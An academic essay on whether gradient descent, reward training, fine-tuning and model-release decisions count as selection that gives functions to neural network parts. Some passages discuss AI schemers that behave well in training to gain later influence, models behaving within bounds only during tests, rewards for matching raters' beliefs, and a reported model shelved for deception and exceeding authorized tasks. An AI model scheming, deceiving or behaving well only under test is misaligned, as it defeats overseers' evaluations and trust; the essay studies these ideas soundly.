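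Elber-Dorozko also points out that some descriptions of an ability are too narrow. Distinguishing zebras from tigers helped our ancestors survive, but they did not evolve that ability separately from the rest of their vision. A network trained only on zebras and tigers might just check for black and white. There may be no principled way to choose the right level of detail, a difficulty philosophers call the *grain problem*.

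There are two ways to describe the function of the general solution to modular addition. The broader description is that its function is to do modular addition on any two numbers. But pairs outside the training set never affected the weights, so right answers to them can't have helped it replace the memorising solution. The narrower description is that its function is to give right answers to the training pairs using small weights. The memorising solution also gave those answers, but it needed larger weights. The narrower description matches the causal history better, while the broader one captures why small weights were enough, since one rule covered all the training pairs. A selected-effects theorist might accept either, but under the narrower description a wrong answer to a new pair would not be a malfunction.

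The same caution applies to experiments that delete part of a network and observe what it can no longer do. Elber-Dorozko recalls a study in which Jonas and Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a microprocessor that could start up three video games. The methods picked out transistors that seemed specific to Donkey Kong or Space Invaders, although nobody had designed a transistor for either game. Deleting a frequency shows what the finished network needs it for, which is a function in Cummins's sense. Showing that the frequency is there *because* of that effect requires following it through training, as Nanda and colleagues did, and preferably interfering with the frequencies that compete with it.

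## A network trained by reward

The one-weight network moved towards an output of 1, which it had never produced, because the training example supplied the right answer. In *reinforcement learning*, the network produces an output and gets only a score for it, from a program or a person. Training makes that output more probable if the score was above average and less probable if it was below. Training still uses gradients, but a good output has to occur before training can make it more probable, just as the pigeon had to hit the button before food could have any effect.

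*Myths and Legends of the Baldwin Effect*, a paper on evolution and learning, gives the example of a system that sorts things into classes and wrongly puts something in class 3. A supervised learner, which is trained on the correct answers, can learn that things of this type belong in class 8, while a reinforcement learner can learn only that they don't belong in class 3.

### Trying answers and scoring them

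The basic methods are called *policy gradients*. The network outputs a probability for each available action, and the computer picks an action at random according to these probabilities, which make up the network's *policy*. Once the reward is known, the weights change by this rule:

change in weights = learning rate × (reward − average reward) × gradient of log(probability of the action taken)

The gradient here is the direction in which the log of that action's probability rises fastest. An above-average reward moves the weights in that direction, and a below-average reward moves them the opposite way.

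*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a version for language models called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which appeared earlier as a competitor to evolution strategies. The Chinese company DeepSeek then used it to train its reasoning model R1. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), one researcher says that R1 might have inspired almost all reinforcement learning on language models that year. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, describe one round of GRPO as four steps:

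1. The model produces several answers to the same question.
2. A program scores each answer, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The computer subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are.
4. The weights move so as to make answers with positive results more probable and answers with negative results less probable.

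If one answer out of ten is right, the average score is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the right answer gets (1 − 0.1)/0.3 = 3 and each wrong answer gets about −0.33. If all ten are wrong, they all get 0 and, as *VeriGate* (2026) notes, the model learns nothing from them. Lewontin's condition of variation therefore applies literally.

A wrong answer therefore loses probability only when the group contains a better one, just as the kittens' covered eye lost its connections only if the other eye was open. This competition among answers is part of the formula, whereas competition among a network's pathways took special experiments to detect.

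Rad and colleagues point out that if the model has no chance of producing a right answer, reward has nothing to strengthen. The same limit applies to the pigeon. However, rewarding one answer can also make other answers that use the same weights more probable, so training may produce some answers that were never rewarded.

### Two speeds of selection

Evolutionary theorists describe selection in a large population by the *replicator equation*:

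growth of a type's share = its share × (its payoff − the average payoff)

The equation can also describe a single learner if we read "share" as "probability". Suppose there are two actions, with rewards of 1 and 0, and the better one has a probability of 0.1. The average reward is then 0.1, so the equation gives a growth rate of 0.1 × (1 − 0.1), or 0.09.

The plain policy gradient is slower. Networks usually calculate their probabilities from numbers called *logits*, and an action becomes more probable as its logit rises relative to the others. In this example each action has one adjustable logit. Leaving out the learning rate, the rule changes them as follows:

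- When the network tries the better action, that action's logit rises by 0.81 and the other's falls by 0.81.
- When the network tries the worse action, the logits move in the same directions, but only by 0.01.

The network tries the better action a tenth of the time, so each logit moves by 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.09, on average. The gap between them changes by 0.18. With two actions, the probability then changes by 0.18 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.0162.

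*Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) explains that the plain policy gradient contains an extra factor of the action's own probability, compared with the replicator equation. A rare action's probability grows slowly under both rules, because both scale growth by the action's current probability. But under the plain policy gradient, the network also learns about a rare action less often, because it rarely tries it. If the better action started at a probability of 0.01, that probability would initially grow at a rate of 0.0099 under the replicator equation and only about 0.0002 under the plain policy gradient.

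The *natural* policy gradient removes this difference. It measures the size of a step by how much the probabilities change, not by how much the weights or logits change. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, note that the natural gradient gives exactly the replicator equation for probabilities calculated from logits in this way. A simple rule for learning from reward also approaches the replicator equation as its steps shrink, according to a theorem that Börgers and Sarin published in 1997 and that *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) restates.

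If the natural policy gradient is selection, so is the plain one. Hennes and colleagues get from the plain rule to one based on the replicator equation by changing a single line, and under both rules the network tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those with above-average rewards. Matching the replicator equation doesn't establish that there is a population, and neither did Frank's law.

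The difference does matter when several actions are equally good. Suppose that there are three actions, two of which earn 1:

| Action | Reward | Probability | Growth under the replicator equation | Growth under the plain policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common and useful | 1 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.079 |
| Rare and useful | 1 | 0.1 | 0.03 | −0.002 |
| Useless | 0 | 0.3 | −0.21 | −0.077 |

Under the replicator equation, both useful actions grow by 30%. Under the plain policy gradient, the rare one shrinks, even though no action has a higher reward. Barzdukas and colleagues proved that, with very small steps, the more common of two equally good options always grows relative to the other. Rad and colleagues reach a similar result for their mathematical model of GRPO, where the correct answer that was most common at the start eventually takes over.

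So reward can explain why a model gives a right answer rather than a wrong one without explaining why it gives that particular right answer. The same was true in modular addition, where certain frequencies came to dominate because they were larger at the start.

### Alice and Bob

Barzdukas and colleagues made two patterns of behaviour compete in one small language model. They put a label, A or B, in front of each of a set of multiple-choice questions and trained the model on two kinds of supplied answers. Answers that began "I am Alice" gave the correct choice for questions labelled A and refused questions labelled B. Answers that began "I am Bob" did the reverse. The model learned to answer in each way about half the time.

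Next, they trained the model by reward on questions labelled A, scoring only whether the answer was right. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labelled A but fell from 40% to zero on the same questions labelled B. When they trained the model on questions labelled B instead, it came to answer as Bob.

The contest shows how to separate functions from side effects. The words "I am Alice" brought no reward by themselves, but they led to right answers, because the model writes its words in order and each depends on those before it. So producing right answers is plausibly their function. The model saw no questions labelled B during the reward training, so refusing them can't have helped Alice to win. The refusals were a side effect of the winning pattern, like the weight of the polar bear's coat.

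Barzdukas and colleagues put both patterns into the model beforehand, and they don't expect their examples to resemble natural cases closely. But similar contests had the same result in three other models, and also when the model reasoned in English under one pattern and in Chinese under the other.

It is less clear whether Alice's answers *reproduce*. Kingsbury's worry about the pigeon applies here too, since the weights cause both the earlier and the later answers. However, each training step uses the answer the model gave, and if a different answer had earned the reward, training would have made that one more probable. This is closer to copying than anything that happens in training on given answers, where the training set determines which answers become more common.

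Garson requires a shared resource but not copying. An answer doesn't persist after the model gives it, so the things that might persist are the model's tendencies to answer in one way or another. The model gives one answer at a time, so when one tendency produces an answer, the others lose that occasion. If occasions to answer count as a resource, these tendencies fit the 2024 definition about as well as the pathways in the last section did.

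### Does the function pass to the weights?

Even if training selects behaviours, it doesn't follow that it selects the weights that produce them, which the computer still changes by calculation.

In biology, it is easy to assign a function to the part that produces an effect. Hearts are for pumping because earlier hearts pumped. A policy gradient doesn't guarantee that the parts it strengthens helped produce the rewarded output. Suppose that two pathways both become active when the right answer is "yes", and that each connects to the output through a final weight. The first final weight is 1 and the second is 0, so only the first pathway affects the output. If the network answers "yes" and earns an above-average reward, both final weights increase by the same amount, even though the second pathway contributed nothing to the answer. This happens because increasing either weight would make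 "yes" more probable.

Turner (2022) originally claimed, in *Reward is not the optimization target*, that reward strengthens the computations that led to it. Turner later withdrew this claim because it is not true in general for policy gradients, and now holds that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations. The brain may be different. On the hypothesis that Garson and Papineau discuss, dopamine strengthens only the connections that took part in the rewarded behaviour.

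Some pathways do meet the stricter standard. When a signal passes twice through the same weight, as in the example with two competing pathways, a pathway with no strength doesn't grow and a weak one grows slowly, so a pathway's growth depends on what it already contributes. Functions can therefore pass from behaviours to groups of weights, but this has to be checked for each group.

### Selection and instruction

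The contrast between instruction and selection, which Edelman carried over from immunology to the brain, helps describe this situation. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) explains that the selection theory of antibodies impressed people who studied learning because it showed how semi-random variation could prepare the body for substances that neither it nor its ancestors had ever encountered. Under selection, a foreign particle only has to affect which of the existing antibody shapes multiply, whereas under instruction it has to supply the right shape itself.

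By this standard, training on given answers is instruction, because each example includes the output the network should produce. *Reinforcement learning with human advice* (2020) makes the same distinction for machines that learn from people. If the teacher only evaluates an action, the learner still has to explore to find the best one, which it doesn't have to do if the teacher names it. In the example with two actions, giving the network the right answer at every step would raise that answer's probability at a rate of 0.162, ten times as fast as the plain policy gradient.

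However, the contrast applies only to the behaviours. When a network outputs probabilities, training on a given answer usually moves the weights in the direction that makes that answer more probable. After a successful try, a policy gradient does the same for the answer the network produced. If the two answers are the same, the weights move in the same direction. In both cases the computer works out a change for every weight instead of choosing between weights that it has tried. Reward training therefore selects behaviours but instructs weights, so the weights may lack a function that the behaviour has.

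### Recruiting a state for what it indicates

Dretske offers another way for an inner part to get a function. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, summarises the account with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. Three things have to be true:

- An internal state of the bird is correlated with red pellets.
- The bird learns to peck when it is in that state.
- It learns this partly *because* the state is correlated with red pellets.

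Learning has then recruited the state as an indicator. Dretske says that the state represents red pellets, and that the bird's thought that there are red pellets in front of it now controls its pecking. A thermostat also has a state that indicates something and causes a response, but the learning requirement excludes it because an engineer connected the state to the response.

Dretske's account gives a function to the pathway that contributed nothing. Its final weight grew because the pathway was active when "yes" was right, so training recruited it for what it indicated, before it had done anything useful. A selected-effects theorist would require it to have helped produce right answers first. Dretske's theory therefore fits gradient descent better, but it does so because it does not require a history of selection.

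It also doesn't require learning by reward. Butlin applies it to AlexNet, a network trained on labelled pictures to sort them into 1,000 categories. Some pattern of activity in AlexNet may correlate with pandas, and training connects that pattern to the answer "panda" because of the correlation. AlexNet meets all three conditions, but Dretske meant them as conditions for being an *agent*, a thing that acts, and Butlin finds it implausible that AlexNet is one.

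### Functions without goals

Butlin's solution is to separate functions from goals. Both kinds of training give a system functions, because its features persist or change according to their effects. Butlin uses Shea's list of function-creating processes to exclude the leaking hose. Butlin adds that learning itself always has a function, from either evolution or a designer, and that this should make us more confident that learning creates standards of success.

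For a system to have a goal, its outputs must also affect its later inputs, and it must learn to exploit this. For example, a network that plays video games may learn to make a move that scores nothing but leads to a position from which it can score highly. Training passes credit back from the later points to the earlier move, so the network makes the move because of what the move contributes to the whole game. AlexNet can't learn this because its answer to one picture doesn't affect which picture it sees next. Butlin concludes that only reinforcement learning produces agents.

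The first half of the argument adds little to Shea's theory. Butlin says training preserves combinations of weights with the right effects, but this was true of the one-weight network only near the end of training. The case for functions therefore still depends on whether Shea's list covers gradient descent.

The second half is more original, but it doesn't divide systems into those trained by selection and those trained by instruction. The network with two actions tries both and comes to choose the better one more often, but its choice doesn't affect what happens next. Problems of this kind are called *bandit problems*, after slot machines, and Butlin says systems for solving them are not generally agents. A system can therefore learn by trial and error without having a goal in this sense.

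GRPO is a harder case for Butlin's theory, because whether it produces agents depends on what counts as an output. If the output is a whole answer, the model faces a bandit problem, which is how Rad and colleagues analyse it. If the output is a single word, each output becomes part of the next input, and training makes early words more probable when they lead to a right answer. The second description seems better, because the model calculates its answer piece by piece. Butlin argues that models trained only to predict the next word are not agents, because their outputs don't affect their inputs during training and nothing evaluates a sequence of outputs. Neither reason applies to GRPO, so it probably produces agents on Butlin's theory.

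### What reward selects inside an AI system

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) say that reward selects *cognitive patterns*, which are computations inside an AI system that influence its actions. For example, one pattern might make a robot grab trash when it sees some. If grabbing trash earns a high reward, training increases the pattern's influence, which is what they mean by selection. They predict that an AI system will tend to have patterns whose behaviour causes those same patterns to gain influence. They add that other factors matter, such as what the system learned before the reward training. A model may also finish training without learning a trick that would have earned more reward, because it never tried it.

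Several quite different motivations could earn the most reward:

- *Fitness-seekers* want the reward itself, or something closely connected to being selected.
- *Schemers* want something else in the long run, such as paperclips, and behave well in training to gain influence later.
- *Kludges* are patchworks of narrower motivations, such as passing tests and pleasing the user, that together earn a high reward.

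The follow-up post *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) stresses that all three could behave identically in training but very differently afterwards.

As a theory of function, the model faces the problems discussed in the last two sections. On Garson's view, gaining influence is not enough for a pattern to have a function, because two patterns that favour the same action may both gain influence without either holding the other back. Mallen and Shlegeris also treat a motivation as a way of predicting behaviour, without claiming that it is a separate mechanism inside the network, so it may not be something that training could keep or discard.

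Turner prefers to say that reward "chisels" patterns of thinking into a network. A chisel alters one block of stone, so the word fits the calculation of weight changes better than "selection" does. Turner's main claim is that a network trained by reward needn't *want* reward. Evolution selected animals for passing on their genes, but people mostly want other things. Turner accepts that training selects for high reward, but argues that it selects equally for whatever accompanies high reward. If a robot earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then selection for reward is also selection for reaching red objects.

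A selected-effects theorist would accept the claim about wanting but not the word "equally". If the robot finds the goal by its shape, the colour plays no part in its success, and reaching red objects is a side effect. If it finds the goal by its colour, heading for red things is how it succeeded, and is plausibly a function. The rewards could be identical in the two cases, so one would have to look inside the robot or change the colour of the goal to tell them apart.

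The same reasoning separates a schemer's function from its aim. A pattern that aims to make paperclips may have gained influence by writing good code. It made no paperclips during training, so making them can't explain why training strengthened it. On an etiological theory, its function would be to write good code, not to make paperclips.

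## A language model from pretraining to release

A chatbot's developer first trains a network to predict text, then adjusts it so that its answers score well with human or automated judges. Along the way, engineers compare training runs and saved versions and drop most of them. Finally, the company decides whether to release the model and whether to build the next one from it. Gradient descent changes a single network in the first two stages, whereas in the other two people choose among existing networks, which looks much more like selection. Yet philosophers who think language models have a selection history have mostly looked for it in the first two stages.

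### Predicting the next word

In *pretraining*, the network receives the start of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next word. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. For example, the first sentence of *Anna Karenina* ends with "every unhappy family is unhappy in its own way." If the network gives "way" a probability of 0.1, the loss is 2.3, and if it gives 0.5, the loss is 0.69. The right answer comes from the passage, so nothing at this stage selects among the network's own attempts.

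In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein call training a form of artificial selection. On their view, the function of a configuration of weights depends on its role in lowering the loss. Mutations in evolution are random, while training moves the weights towards lower loss. They think this difference doesn't matter to theories that explain representation by function, because in both cases an optimization process creates a goal, and with it a difference between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

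They seem right that randomness doesn't matter, since selection can work on variation that already leans in a useful direction. But gradient descent, unlike evolution, also never runs the alternatives. This difference is harder to dismiss, because their reason for dismissing randomness doesn't address it. A process can head for a definite end point without giving anything a function, as in the example of the cooling tea. If the loss is a goal because engineers chose it, then the goal comes from the engineers and not from any selection.

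There is also a gap between what has a function on this account and what represents. Goldstein and Levinstein hold that a network represents the world through its *activations*, the temporary patterns of activity that occur while it processes a text. Training shapes the weights, which last, but an activation that occurs during a conversation today was never there for training to favour. Millikan's derived functions would allow activations to have functions, because a state can get a function from the device that produces it. Similarly, evolution kept the machinery in a toad's brain for detecting prey, although each firing of it happens only once. But activations would get functions this way only if the weights have functions.

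Even if they do, it is not obvious that predicting text would favour keeping track of anything except text. The published version of *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* accepts that pretraining puts no direct pressure on a network to represent the world, but argues that representing the world may be a good *means* of predicting text, as some grasp of physics would help with predicting a physics textbook.

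Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, give a more detailed argument for this, based on efficiency. People can describe the same state of the world in many ways. If each of 50 facts could be put into any of 200 sentence forms, a network that memorised every sentence would have to store 10,000 items, while one that represented facts and forms separately would need only 250. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that there is strong selection pressure for inner states that track the facts behind the text.

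Coelho Mollo and Millière's best example is Othello-GPT, a small network that researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The researchers could work out from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. When they altered the activations so that a piece changed sides, the network's predictions of legal moves changed to fit the new position. Coelho Mollo and Millière limit their claim about pretraining to domains like this one, where fixed rules determine what can come next, which is much less true of ordinary text.

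These experiments were on a finished network, so they show only that tracking the board has a function in Cummins's sense. The argument from efficiency makes it likely that the tracking also displaced something during training, as the general method for modular addition displaced memorising. But "selection pressure" can also mean only that a less efficient network would have done worse if there had been one. Such hypothetical rivals have no effects, just as the paths a rolling stone doesn't take have none.

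An early version of Coelho Mollo and Millière's paper left open whether training involves the relevant kind of selection, and relied instead on Shea's view that learning can be enough by itself to give states functions. The published version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), requires a history of selection but counts learning as one way to have such a history. The change makes little difference on Shea's theory, since the same states get functions either way. But calling learning a form of selection begs the question against anyone who thinks that functions need rivals or copies.

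The early version also suggested that a model can acquire a function temporarily, from its prompt. If the prompt pairs a few colour names with numerical colour codes, a large model can often supply the code for a new colour without any change to its weights. There is some evidence that networks do this by doing something like gradient descent internally. But if gradient descent isn't selection, an internal imitation of it isn't either. The temporary function seems better classed as a derived function, provided that training gave the network the function of adapting to examples.

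### What fine-tuning keeps

Coelho Mollo and Millière now treat *fine-tuning*, the stage that uses judgements of the model's answers, as their most straightforward case. In the usual method with human judges, the model produces several answers to each prompt, and people rank them by standards such as honesty and helpfulness. Engineers train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict these rankings, and then use its scores to reward the language model. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, inner states that help the model to give true answers persist through this training because of the information they carry, so carrying that information is their function. The model need not be very accurate for this to hold, and if it makes things up, its inner states are failing to perform their function.

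This fine-tuning fits selection better than pretraining does. The model's own answers compete for probability, as the last section described. Fine-tuning also starts with inner states that pretraining produced, and some of these could last while others fade. Garson's theory requires that kind of history, but the states would also have to affect one another's chances of lasting by using a common resource.

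However, an inner state can last through fine-tuning without being useful. Developers commonly add a penalty that keeps the model close to its original behaviour, which protects useful and useless states alike. To test whether a state survives because it improves accuracy, one could fine-tune two copies of the same pretrained model with the same penalty, rewarding one for accurate answers and the other only for a certain style. If the state lasted equally well in both, its contribution to accuracy would not explain its survival.

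It is also unclear what fine-tuning favours. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that current language models have serious trouble meeting the requirement of a selection history. It concludes that the inner states of a pretrained model represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects those states towards human beliefs as expressed in texts and ratings. On this view, neither pretraining nor fine-tuning favours tracking the world itself.

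Suppose that raters judge answers to 100 questions and approve of those that match their own beliefs, which are correct on 90 of them. A tendency to give true answers would earn 90 approvals, while a tendency to give the answers that raters believe would earn 100. The two tendencies give different answers on only ten questions, but the reward favours the raters' beliefs on all ten. If selection has to favour a trait over its alternatives, matching the raters' beliefs has a better claim to be the function than giving true answers.

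Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that raters' beliefs usually depend on the facts. When a rater approves of a true answer because she has looked it up, the fact helps explain the reward, much as the presence of a fly helps explain why a frog's snap at it led to a meal. This is a fair point about the 90 questions, but a model that repeats a rater's mistake gets the same reward as it would for the truth, whereas a frog that snaps at a pellet gets no food.

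The objection is weaker when the judge is automatic. If a program runs a model's code and rewards the model when the output is right, the reward depends on what the code does, not on what anyone believes about it. The function might still be only to pass that program's checks, which is less than writing good code. Whether fine-tuning selects for human belief therefore depends on the method, and a single model may go through both kinds of fine-tuning.

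### A borrowed history

Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, accepts that training involves genuine selection but distinguishes it from selection by the world. Over many generations, frogs that failed to catch flies went hungry, so the animal whose states track flies was also the one whose survival depended on catching them. Training, by contrast, selects a language model for suitable language. Any connection with the facts comes from the raters, who have dealt with the world themselves, so the model's selection history borrows its connection with the world from them. Cojocariu doesn't think that rewarding factual accuracy avoids this, because the model receives only a single number, which reflects a judgement about a piece of text.

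Cojocariu doesn't offer this as an objection to there being selection, and it would fail as one. Shepherds bred the ancestors of sheepdogs because they liked how those dogs herded. The shepherds set the standard, and it served their interests, but the dogs were still the ones selected, and herding is plausibly the function of some of their behaviour. Language models also aren't unusual in receiving so little. A frog's lineage receives nothing from the flies except some number of surviving offspring.

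Cojocariu imagines settlers on Mars who bring a language model from Earth. They soon use words like "outside" differently, because going outside is lethal, but the model keeps suggesting that they step outside for fresh air until someone trains it on text the settlers have written. Cojocariu takes this to show that the model's states vary with text about a world rather than with the world. But on an etiological theory, a function doesn't change as soon as the surroundings do. If someone moved frogs to a pond where every small dark moving thing was a pellet, the frogs' detectors would still be for catching food. The example may show something about what the model represents, but a mismatch with new surroundings doesn't show that the model's states lack functions.

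The surviving part of the objection is close to the conclusion of *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, that the selection is for producing text that satisfies people who know about the world. Producing such text could be a legitimate function, but Coelho Mollo and Millière need the function to be tracking the world. The remaining objection also depends on how developers train present models. In a post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to recent models for controlling robots, which are trained on images, the robot's own bodily states and its actions together. They argue that at least some inner states of these models last because they help the robot change its surroundings in the right way.

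### Choosing among finished networks

According to the same post, an inner state must have been selected because the information it carries helped the *system* to persist or reproduce. Put this way, the requirement fits pretraining and fine-tuning rather badly, because a network that performs poorly during training is changed but continues to exist. Whether the whole system persists depends on what its developers do next.

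Developers save copies of a network during training, and may also train it several times with different settings or random starting weights. They then test the resulting networks and keep the best. This process meets several of the criteria for selection that gradient descent did not meet. The alternatives are real networks, the developers run each of them, and the rejected ones are left unused or deleted. Training runs also share a limited supply of computers, so stopping a bad run can let a better one continue. This is close to the shared resource that Garson's 2024 definition of a population requires. Goldstein and Levinstein's phrase "artificial selection" describes this stage much better than it describes gradient descent.

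Choosing once is still only a kind of sorting. It becomes cumulative selection if the engineers train the winner further, produce new variants of it and choose again, and the difference can be large. Suppose that variants differ in test score with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of 10 is then about 1.5 points above average, and the best of 50 about 2.2. But if the engineers choose the best of 10, make 10 new variants that differ around *its* score by the same amount, and do this for five rounds, they gain about 7.7 points from the same total of 50 variants. (This assumes that the scores are accurate. If a version won through luck in the test, its descendants won't inherit the luck.)

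A reader's comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's post raised a worry that applies here too. An engineer who adjusts an ordinary automatic controller, such as one that keeps a machine at a steady speed, also keeps the settings that guide it successfully. A language model may be no different from such a controller as far as functions are concerned. If the engineer tried several settings and kept the one that held the speed steady, it seems right that this setting is for holding the speed steady, and that a controller that drifts from it is malfunctioning. Most people would accept this verdict, whereas the rocks on the beach were a problem because nobody thinks they can malfunction. It would take more than this to show that the controller represents anything.

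More importantly, choosing among candidates explains only the differences between them. If ten saved versions all contain the same pathway for detecting the end of a sentence, choosing the best of the ten can't explain why the pathway is there. On Buller's strong theory, a trait has a function only if selection favoured it over alternatives, so the choice gives this pathway no function. It might give one to whatever made the winner better, such as a greater tendency to check its sums. Most of what a language model can do was probably present in all the serious candidates, so selection among them does occur but explains only a small part of the model.

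### A model that OpenAI shelved

The decision to release a model is a choice of this kind, with larger consequences. On September 28, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model's problems included deception and trouble staying within the tasks it was authorized to do. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* recounts the November release of a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

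To serve many users, a company copies a released model's weights onto many machines, and each copy has the values it has because the original had them. A shelved model may stay in storage indefinitely, but the company doesn't copy it in this way. So if a company releases one model and shelves another because of how they behave, the result is differential reproduction as well as differential retention. Millikan's theory therefore applies more easily to a released model than to a network that has just finished training.

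The reports support one half of such a story, namely that bad results in alignment tests kept GPT-6.1 Astra from release. The other half is that GPT-6.2 Astra was released partly because it did better. This is plausible, because OpenAI would presumably have held it back too if it had done as badly, and the company said in November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. But the two models may not have been competing for a single release. Shelving the first might not have changed the second's chances, in which case each model just had to meet the same standard. That could still be selection on Lewontin's account, but the models wouldn't be a population on Garson's.

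If this was selection, it favoured behaving acceptably *in the tests*. Staying within authorized tasks could well be a function of whatever made the difference between the two models, since doing so is how a model passes. But a model that stayed within bounds only during tests would pass just as easily, so restraint outside them could not be what got a model released. Both models could presumably write grammatical English, so on the strong theory the decision gave that ability no function. On Buller's weak theory the ability might have one, provided that later models inherit it, because a model that couldn't write would not have been copied either.

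### Whether models have offspring

Whether a later model inherits anything from an earlier one depends on how its developers build it. Inheritance is clearest when the successor starts from its predecessor's weights. This meets Kingsbury's conditions for descent at least as well as one step of gradient descent does. Unlike in gradient descent, some networks also have several successors and others have none. For example, a company can fine-tune one pretrained model into a chatbot, a programming assistant and a smaller experimental system, and build nothing from another.

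The decision to build on a model is separate from the decision to release it. A popular model has no descendants if nobody builds on it, and a shelved model could become the ancestor of every later one if its developers corrected its faults by training it further. The names GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 don't show whether the second was made by training the first further. If it was, the line continued after GPT-6.1 was shelved, and most of what was in GPT-6.1 may have survived in GPT-6.2.

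A successor can also start from new random weights and learn from text that an older model wrote. Its *behaviour* can then be a copy in Millikan's sense. If the older model began every answer with an apology and developers trained the new one on those answers, the new one would tend to apologise too. When developers keep only the best answers, the quality of the older model's behaviours affects which ones are copied. But the new network may not produce the behaviour in the same way, since two networks can give the same answers by different calculations. A family of copied behaviours therefore needn't come with a family of copied pathways, and the behaviour could have a direct function even if the pathway behind it had none.

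In a third case, the developers reuse only the recipe, meaning the training program, the data and the settings. Neither model is then a copy of the other, just as hearts are not copies of one another but develop from copied genes. If engineers keep the changes to a recipe that led to better models and drop the others, the recipes form a line of copies under selection, and the models are produced from them. Millikan's definition allows for such indirect copying, so the parts of a network might have functions even though every network in the line started from random weights.

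Selection among recipes could explain only the parts that a recipe produces reliably. For example, it could explain why networks that learn modular addition use frequencies, but not why one network uses its particular five frequencies.

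## Functions that come from designers and users

If gradient descent isn't selection, the parts of a trained network can't get functions from being selected in training. The people who wrote the training program, chose the examples and used the finished network did have purposes, but it is harder to say whether those purposes give a function to a pathway that no engineer planned and nobody yet understands.

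*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes neural networks as grown rather than built. Yet researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study what happens inside trained networks, regularly attribute functions to their parts. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines the field's aim as describing the function of different components.

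### How a product inherits a function

Millikan's derived proper functions are the obvious place to start, because a thing can have one without any history of selection of its own. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, explains them with Millikan's example of a chameleon, assuming that its colour changes are for camouflage:

1. The mechanism that rearranges pigment in the skin has a *relational* function, which is to produce a colour that matches whatever the chameleon is sitting on.
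2. If the chameleon is on a green-brown branch, the mechanism has the *adapted* function of producing green-brown.
3. The resulting pattern may be one that no chameleon has ever shown before. It has no ancestors, so it has no direct function.
4. The mechanism produces patterns to hide the chameleon from predators. This purpose lies beyond making the pattern, so it passes to the pattern as a derived function.

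The pattern gets a purpose from the mechanism only if the mechanism achieves that purpose by making the pattern. If the mechanism also helped keep the animal warm in some other way, the pattern would not be for warmth.

A product can also have a function even if it is defective. Millikan requires only that it was produced in a roughly normal way, and she doesn't define "roughly". So a blotchy pattern that stands out against the branch still has the function of hiding the chameleon. Natural selection must have acted on the mechanism that produced the pattern, but the pattern itself need not belong to a population or have competed with other patterns.

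Synapses that survive pruning can have derived functions in the same way, because the mechanism that prunes them evolved. Conley points out that this is also true of the products of trial-and-error learning, so the older theory can explain the functions of both without Garson's generalized theory.

Garson admits that this works but considers it an ad hoc addition, needed only because the older theory required reproduction. Conley replies that Garson's theory is then better only if it can define a population without mentioning reproduction, and the example of the container of shaken rocks casts doubt on that. Roloff adds that derived functions are not an extra theory, because some mechanisms clearly have the function of matching one thing to another, and adapted and derived functions just describe what such a mechanism is supposed to do in a particular case. Garson's theory would need them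 too.

Roloff also answers Garson and Papineau's argument that an addict's drug-seeking can't have a derived function. On Roloff's view, the dopamine that the drug releases still strengthens synapses in the normal way, and only its source is abnormal, much as a coffee machine with no coffee in it isn't broken. Roloff concludes that the strengthened synapses have derived functions. This seems right, but it is less clear what those functions are. Roloff connects them with both the evolved purpose of the learning system and the drug-taking that strengthened the synapses, which would give the synapses different functions.

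### A training program as the producer

For this to apply to gradient descent, the training program must have a function of its own. It can get one from its history. Programmers copy training code from project to project because it lowers the loss, and stop using code that doesn't, so the code has been copied and selected even if the networks haven't. The program can also get a function from its makers, since Millikan thinks that human intentions have functions, which pass to the things people make. Either way, the program's function is relational, in that it is supposed to produce weights that fit whatever examples it receives.

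In the one-weight network, the example had an input of 1 and a right answer of 1. The program therefore had the adapted function of producing a weight near 1, and the weight has the derived function of turning an input of 1 into an output of 1. The tea's temperature followed the same arithmetic, but nothing that produced it had the function of bringing tea to room temperature, so the tea isn't *supposed* to be at that temperature.

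This account also makes better sense of the unit that got stuck at a weight of −1. Its network can count as a defective product because it is supposed to output 1 but outputs 0.

So a trained network can have etiological functions even if gradient descent is not selection, but it is harder to say what its parts are for. Millikan's other main example is the dance a honeybee performs to direct other bees to nectar. Evolved rules link the features of the dance to the location of the nectar, so one can say what each feature is for. No such rule links a set of training examples to a particular pathway. Two training runs on the same addition problems can produce networks that use different frequencies, and the training program has performed its function in both. The derived function belongs first to the whole network, and a pathway has one only through its contribution to the whole.

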